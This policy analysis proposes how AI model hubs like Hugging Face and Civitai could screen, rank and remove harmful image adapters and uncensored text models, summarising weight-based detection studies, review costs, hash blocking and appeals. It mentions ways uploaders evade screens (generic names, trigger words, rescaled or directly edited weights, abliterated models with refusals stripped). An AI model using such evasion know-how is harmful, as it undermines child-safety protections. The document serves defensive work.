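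Staff could check models before or after they reach these pages. Checking afterwards delays nobody, but the hub can't recall copies that people have downloaded, and the fake OpenAI release reached first place in less than 18 hours. One compromise is to keep new models below a set position, say 300th, until someone has checked them. Popular releases would then sometimes wait over a weekend, and the hub would be tempted to exempt well-known publishers. An exemption would favour big companies over a student with a good speech recogniser, and on Hugging Face it would probably cover the new owner's models. Paying staff to check models at weekends would be fairer.

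### Setting conditions for a place

Some conditions require no judgement about harm. For example, the hub can count only likes from accounts that have existed for a while and done something else on the site. Bought likes often come from throwaway accounts, as most of those on the fake OpenAI release apparently did. Cheats who are willing to wait can age their accounts first, so this condition supports review but can't replace it.

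The hub can require Spaces that edit photographs to check the finished picture. Bouchaud and Semenzin found that the few Spaces with such a check typically use a ready-made Stable Diffusion function that detects explicit content and returns an error message instead of the picture. An honest author could add it with little effort. It would also block lawful nude art, so it makes more sense as a condition for appearing in the default list than for being hosted at all.

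The hub can also ask uploaders to declare what they trained on. In *Safety by Design*, a progress report for the child-protection nonprofit Thorn (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), Civitai said it was considering asking uploaders whether they had cleaned their training data. It worried that the answers might guide abusers to models without safeguards. The hub could avoid that by keeping the answers private. Some uploaders will lie, but the hub can remove a model over a false declaration without proving what the model can do.

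Staff approve one version of a model or Space, but its author can replace the files the next day. The approval should lapse when the weights or code change.

### Screening without trusting the uploader

Software can easily search names, tags and sample pictures, which catches careless uploaders. It would have found the celebrity adapters with explicit file names that Transformer reported in 2025, but not the copies called "Test model". The information that training software leaves inside the file can't be relied on to identify such copies, because it is often sparse and uploaders control all of it. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, surveyed 63,288 image adapters. About 21% came from a program that records the training in detail, and 45% from one that records little beyond the base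 model, the length of training and a single trigger word.

Another option is to run the adapter and look at the results. To test an undressing adapter, staff can use an AI-generated picture of an adult, as the 2026 audit did. They can't run an equivalent test for child abuse images. In the US and some other countries, even attempting to generate them is illegal, whatever the purpose, according to *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari et al., 2026), a study by researchers at MIT, Boston University and Thorn.

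The researchers examined what each adapter does inside its base model. An image generator starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains. They loaded each adapter onto its base model, fed in noise without a prompt, and recorded the numbers passing through a few internal layers at each step, but never converted the result into a picture. They averaged those numbers over many noise samples to get a fingerprint for each adapter, then trained a simple classifier to tell the fingerprints apart.

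Researchers tested a classifier on 126 adapters made for generating child abuse images, and on ordinary and adult adapters from Civitai. The abuse adapters stayed with authorised organisations throughout. The classifier caught all 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 34 for its successor SDXL and all 74 for FLUX, a larger generator. It wrongly flagged under 1% of ordinary adapters for the first two models and 4.2% for FLUX. It also flagged a few per cent of the adult adapters, though some of those may have been trained on abuse images.

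These are good results from small samples. Catching 18 out of 18 is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 15%, and catching 74 out of 74 is consistent with a rate of up to about 4%. People had also already identified the 126 adapters, and those still hidden may be harder to recognise.

Africa and colleagues avoid running the model at all. If an adapter teaches one subject, the strongest part of its grid of corrections, BA, looks roughly like

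BA ≈ γ w aᵀ

where a is a list of numbers describing the cue that sets the adapter off, w is a list describing what it then adds to the picture, and γ is the strength of the effect. A standard calculation recovers the direction of w whatever the size of γ, so changing the trigger word or turning down the strength doesn't hide the subject. An ordinary computer can do this without a graphics card.

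To avoid handling illegal material, the researchers trained 957 harmless adapters on subjects such as birds, textures and faces of different ages. They report accuracy as AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random example of its target above a random example of something else, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier scored 0.993 at telling children, youths and adults apart, and it made no confident mistakes on 627 adapters unrelated to age. It still scored 0.96 for children when the researchers hid the age behind a trigger word.

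However, the researchers tested no sexual adapters. Most adapters that draw children are innocent, such as one for illustrating picture books, so a flag for age means little without separate evidence of sexual content. The researchers also found two moderately effective ways to evade the screen, and withheld the details.

Neither study covers the undressing adapter, because both used base models that generate pictures from text and this adapter modifies an image editor. Even if the first method carried over, it would probably show that the adapter had learned adult material, which is also true of adapters trained on lawful pornography. Staff would still have to try the adapter on an AI-generated picture.

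Another method, from Qiu and colleagues, finds the words an adapter responds to most strongly without generating pictures, then generates pictures only for a shortlist. When tested on one right and one wrong concept per adapter, it was correct 98% of the time. It could reveal that a file called "Test model" draws a particular actress, but because it generates pictures, a hub can't use it on suspected child abuse models.

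In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) made 38 adapters for a small Llama text model. A classifier using only the weights perfectly separated healthy adapters from those trained towards harmful or unhelpful answers. But when Paul built adapters by editing the weights directly instead of training them, the same classifier rated every one as healthier than the harmful trained ones. The test was imperfect because the edited adapters mostly produced gibberish, but the classifier might also miss abliterated models, which are usually made by editing weights directly. Hubs have less need to screen the weights of text models, because they can run a suspect model on a set of harmful requests and count how often it refuses.

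None of these researchers has reported results from a live hub, where the amount of computing needed would matter too. Suriyakumar and colleagues used 512 noise samples per adapter for the two smaller generators. If each sample takes about as much computing as one picture, screening 200,000 adapters a month would take as much as making 102 million pictures. Civitai's generator handled roughly that many requests a month in 2024, judging by figures in *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025). For FLUX the researchers used only four samples and still caught everything, though with the most false alarms. A hub could check every adapter's weights first and run the noise-sample test only on doubtful ones. Africa and colleagues found that combining the two methods worked better than either alone.

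### Why promoted models come first

Suppose that 1% of models are harmful, and that a screen catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of harmless models. These figures are invented, though the 5% is close to the worst result above.

| | Whole hub | Promoted models |
|---|---|---|
| Models screened | 3,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful models | 30,000 | 10 |
| Harmful models flagged | 27,000 | 9 |
| Harmless models flagged | 148,500 | about 50 |
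| Total flagged | 175,500 | about 59 |
| Harmful models missed | 3,000 | 1 |
| Time to review the flags, at ten minutes each | 29,250 hours | about 10 hours |

In both columns, only about 15% of the flagged models are harmful, because harmless models far outnumber harmful ones and give the screen more chances to make mistakes. A hub that removed everything its screen flagged would delete more than five harmless models for every harmful one. People have to review the flags, and one person could do that for promoted models in two days. Staff could also skip the screen and read all 1,000 pages in about 167 hours, which might catch the harmful model the screen missed.

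Reviewing promoted models first leaves 29,990 harmful models available to anyone who searches by name or follows a link. On Civitai, the 100 most popular celebrity models accounted for just under 10% of celebrity-model downloads. Checking those 100 would have been very efficient, since they were only 0.3% of the models, but it would have left just over 90% of the downloads unaffected.

So the hub shouldn't limit its checks to promoted models. Reviewing all 175,500 flags would take about 17 people a year, at 1,700 working hours each. If each person cost $80,000, the total would be $1.4 million, or about 1% of Hugging Face's estimated revenue. The cost would rise quickly if the screen were less accurate. If it wrongly flagged 20% of harmless models, reviewers would face 594,000 false alarms.

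### Demoting, gating or removing

Hugging Face's 2023 list of responses to a flagged model leaves the two middle steps, gating the model and making it private, to its owner. Gating makes visitors accept conditions or ask permission before they download. A hub that wants a usable middle option has to be able to gate a model itself.

Another option is to run a model without letting people download it, the reverse of Delangue's compromise over GPT-4chan. Civitai reports doing this with some models on its own generator, where it can filter prompts and load a small add-on that suppresses one concept and leaves the rest of the model alone. If people could download the model, they could remove the add-on. However, a hub's legal exposure is greatest for models it runs.

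| What staff find | A reasonable response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An adapter made for child abuse images | Remove it, report it and block copies | It has no lawful use, and staff can't legally test it |
| An undressing adapter | Remove it and block copies | Demotion leaves it available to people who search |
| A model with many lawful uses that can also make abusive pictures | Offer it only through the hub's own generator | The hub can check each request |
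| An uncensored text model that nobody advertises for attacks | Keep it in search but off default lists, and tell the uploader | Most users are lawful, and professionals can still find it |
| A model that staff can't classify | Keep it off promoted lists until a fixed date | The hub stops promoting it without deciding against the uploader |

An adult tag warns visitors about a tool but also helps them find it. A hub can partly separate these uses by letting visitors exclude the tag but not search for it. This would inconvenience people looking for lawful adult art, so the hub might apply it only to image-editing tools. For the uncensored text models that Stokel-Walker counted, the hub could keep tags such as "abliterated" searchable but stop suggesting them to people who haven't typed them. The hub can tell from its logs whether visitors are using a tag to choose between tools. If they are,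 many will filter by the tag, open several similar tools in a row and download one.

### Blocking copies

When Civitai confirms that a model is harmful, it adds the file's hash to a list, blocks later uploads of the same file and searches its existing catalogue for matches every day, according to Portnoff and Simpson. By April 2025 it had removed 258 models built to make child abuse images and blocked 380 attempts to upload one. Some people evidently keep trying, and the figures don't count slightly altered files that got through.

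A weight fingerprint might catch those. The classifier built by Africa and colleagues performed almost as well after they rescaled the weights or saved them at lower precision, both of which change a file's hash. They tested whether the fingerprint still revealed the subject, but not whether it could identify a copy of a particular file. A hub would have to test that itself.

Thorn also keeps a shared list of hashes for models it has verified were built to make child abuse images. Invoke, which sells image-generation software, uses the list and reports that nobody has ever tried to upload a listed model to its hosted service. If hubs also shared their lists for undressing tools, matches elsewhere would help show where removed models went. Hubs now see displacement only indirectly, such as when searches for a removed model end without a download.

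### Publishing the rules and hearing appeals

The hub should publish what its rankings count, which positions people have paid for, and when it changes a default order. It can keep the exact formula secret to make cheating harder. It should also keep a private record of which version of a model each reviewer checked, what they decided and why.

Lawyers may dislike that record because a victim in Europe could use it to prove that staff had opened the page of the adapter that hurt her, even though American and European law both largely protect voluntary checks. If this fear is shaping the work, staff will leave flagged models unopened, or settle cases by phone and write nothing down. A deadline for deciding every flag would reveal the unopened models, and spot checks of the written reasons would reveal the undocumented decisions.

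Uploaders need to know when staff have demoted or removed their models, and someone other than the first reviewer should hear any appeal. If reviewers wrongly remove 2% of the 148,500 harmless models in the invented example, 2,970 people lose lawful work. Frequent reversals on appeal are one sign of wrongful removals. A low number of appeals is weak evidence that reviewers are getting it right, because some uploaders won't bother to appeal and others won't notice a demotion. A second reviewer should therefore also check a random sample of unchallenged removals.

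People who report models need a fair hearing as well. Portnoff found that Civitai asked anyone reporting a model for evidence that it had made the offending picture. This guards against malicious reports, but the girl can't supply such evidence, and trying to produce it for a child abuse model is a crime. The hub should accept a report that explains why the model is suspicious and do the testing or screening itself.

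### Measuring whether it works

A hub can't easily find out what its screen misses by checking models at random. In the invented example, 2,824,500 models pass the screen and 3,000 of them are harmful, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about one. The hub would do better to collect harmful models that outsiders report and see how many the screen had already flagged. If it had flagged 150 out of 200, its real catch rate would be nearer 75% than 90%. That estimate may still be too high, since outsiders tend to find models with revealing names. To test the screen on models with generic names, the hub could hide the descriptions of models it has already removed and screen them again.

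The hub also needs to know whether demotion reduces use. Randomised tests on harmless models and its own download logs can help it estimate this. If the hub demotes one undressing tool and total downloads of such tools barely change, it should act against the whole group.

### What hubs have promised

In April 2024 Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit that promotes responsible technology, launched a set of child-safety principles for AI companies. Thorn (2025) lists eleven signatories, including Civitai but not Hugging Face. Two of the principles apply directly to hubs. In one, signatories promise to host other people's models in a way that minimises the number that can make child abuse images. In the other, they promise to remove models built for that purpose, and services that undress children, from their platforms and search results. Neither promise covers how hubs order their lists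 or whether they sell places on them.

Civitai has kept the second promise better than the first. Besides its hash list, it said it bans any tool designed to undress people, real or fictional, so the undressing adapter breaks its rules even though it depicts nobody in particular. Moderators periodically searched titles and descriptions to enforce the ban, and by April 2025 they had removed 19 such tools, up from four at the previous count. That number seems low, given that one of the site's 30 most downloaded adapters had a name referring to undressing.

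Civitai had not begun to assess models before hosting them, but it told Thorn that it hoped to launch a trial system in 2025 that would run models on set prompts and scan the results. Testing for child abuse images this way is legally dangerous. In April 2026, Suriyakumar and colleagues wrote that Civitai still depended on users and outsiders to report harmful models. Civitai supplied all of its own figures, and Thorn did not audit them.

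Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a review of the first year, called hosting and search "untapped chokepoints" and said hubs were not consistently checking models before publishing them. Thorn has an interest in recommending more screening because it sells detection software and helped develop one of the screening methods, but Civitai's own account supports the criticism. In December 2025 Thorn (2025) announced a safety protocol, written with the AI Security Institute, that includes guidance for model hosts.

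Hugging Face's promises in the 2023 newsletter included researching which models people were most likely to misuse and improving documentation for the most downloaded ones. Both fit the idea of checking the most popular models first. But the company gave no targets, and three years later Senator Hassan had to ask it by letter how many Spaces it had removed.
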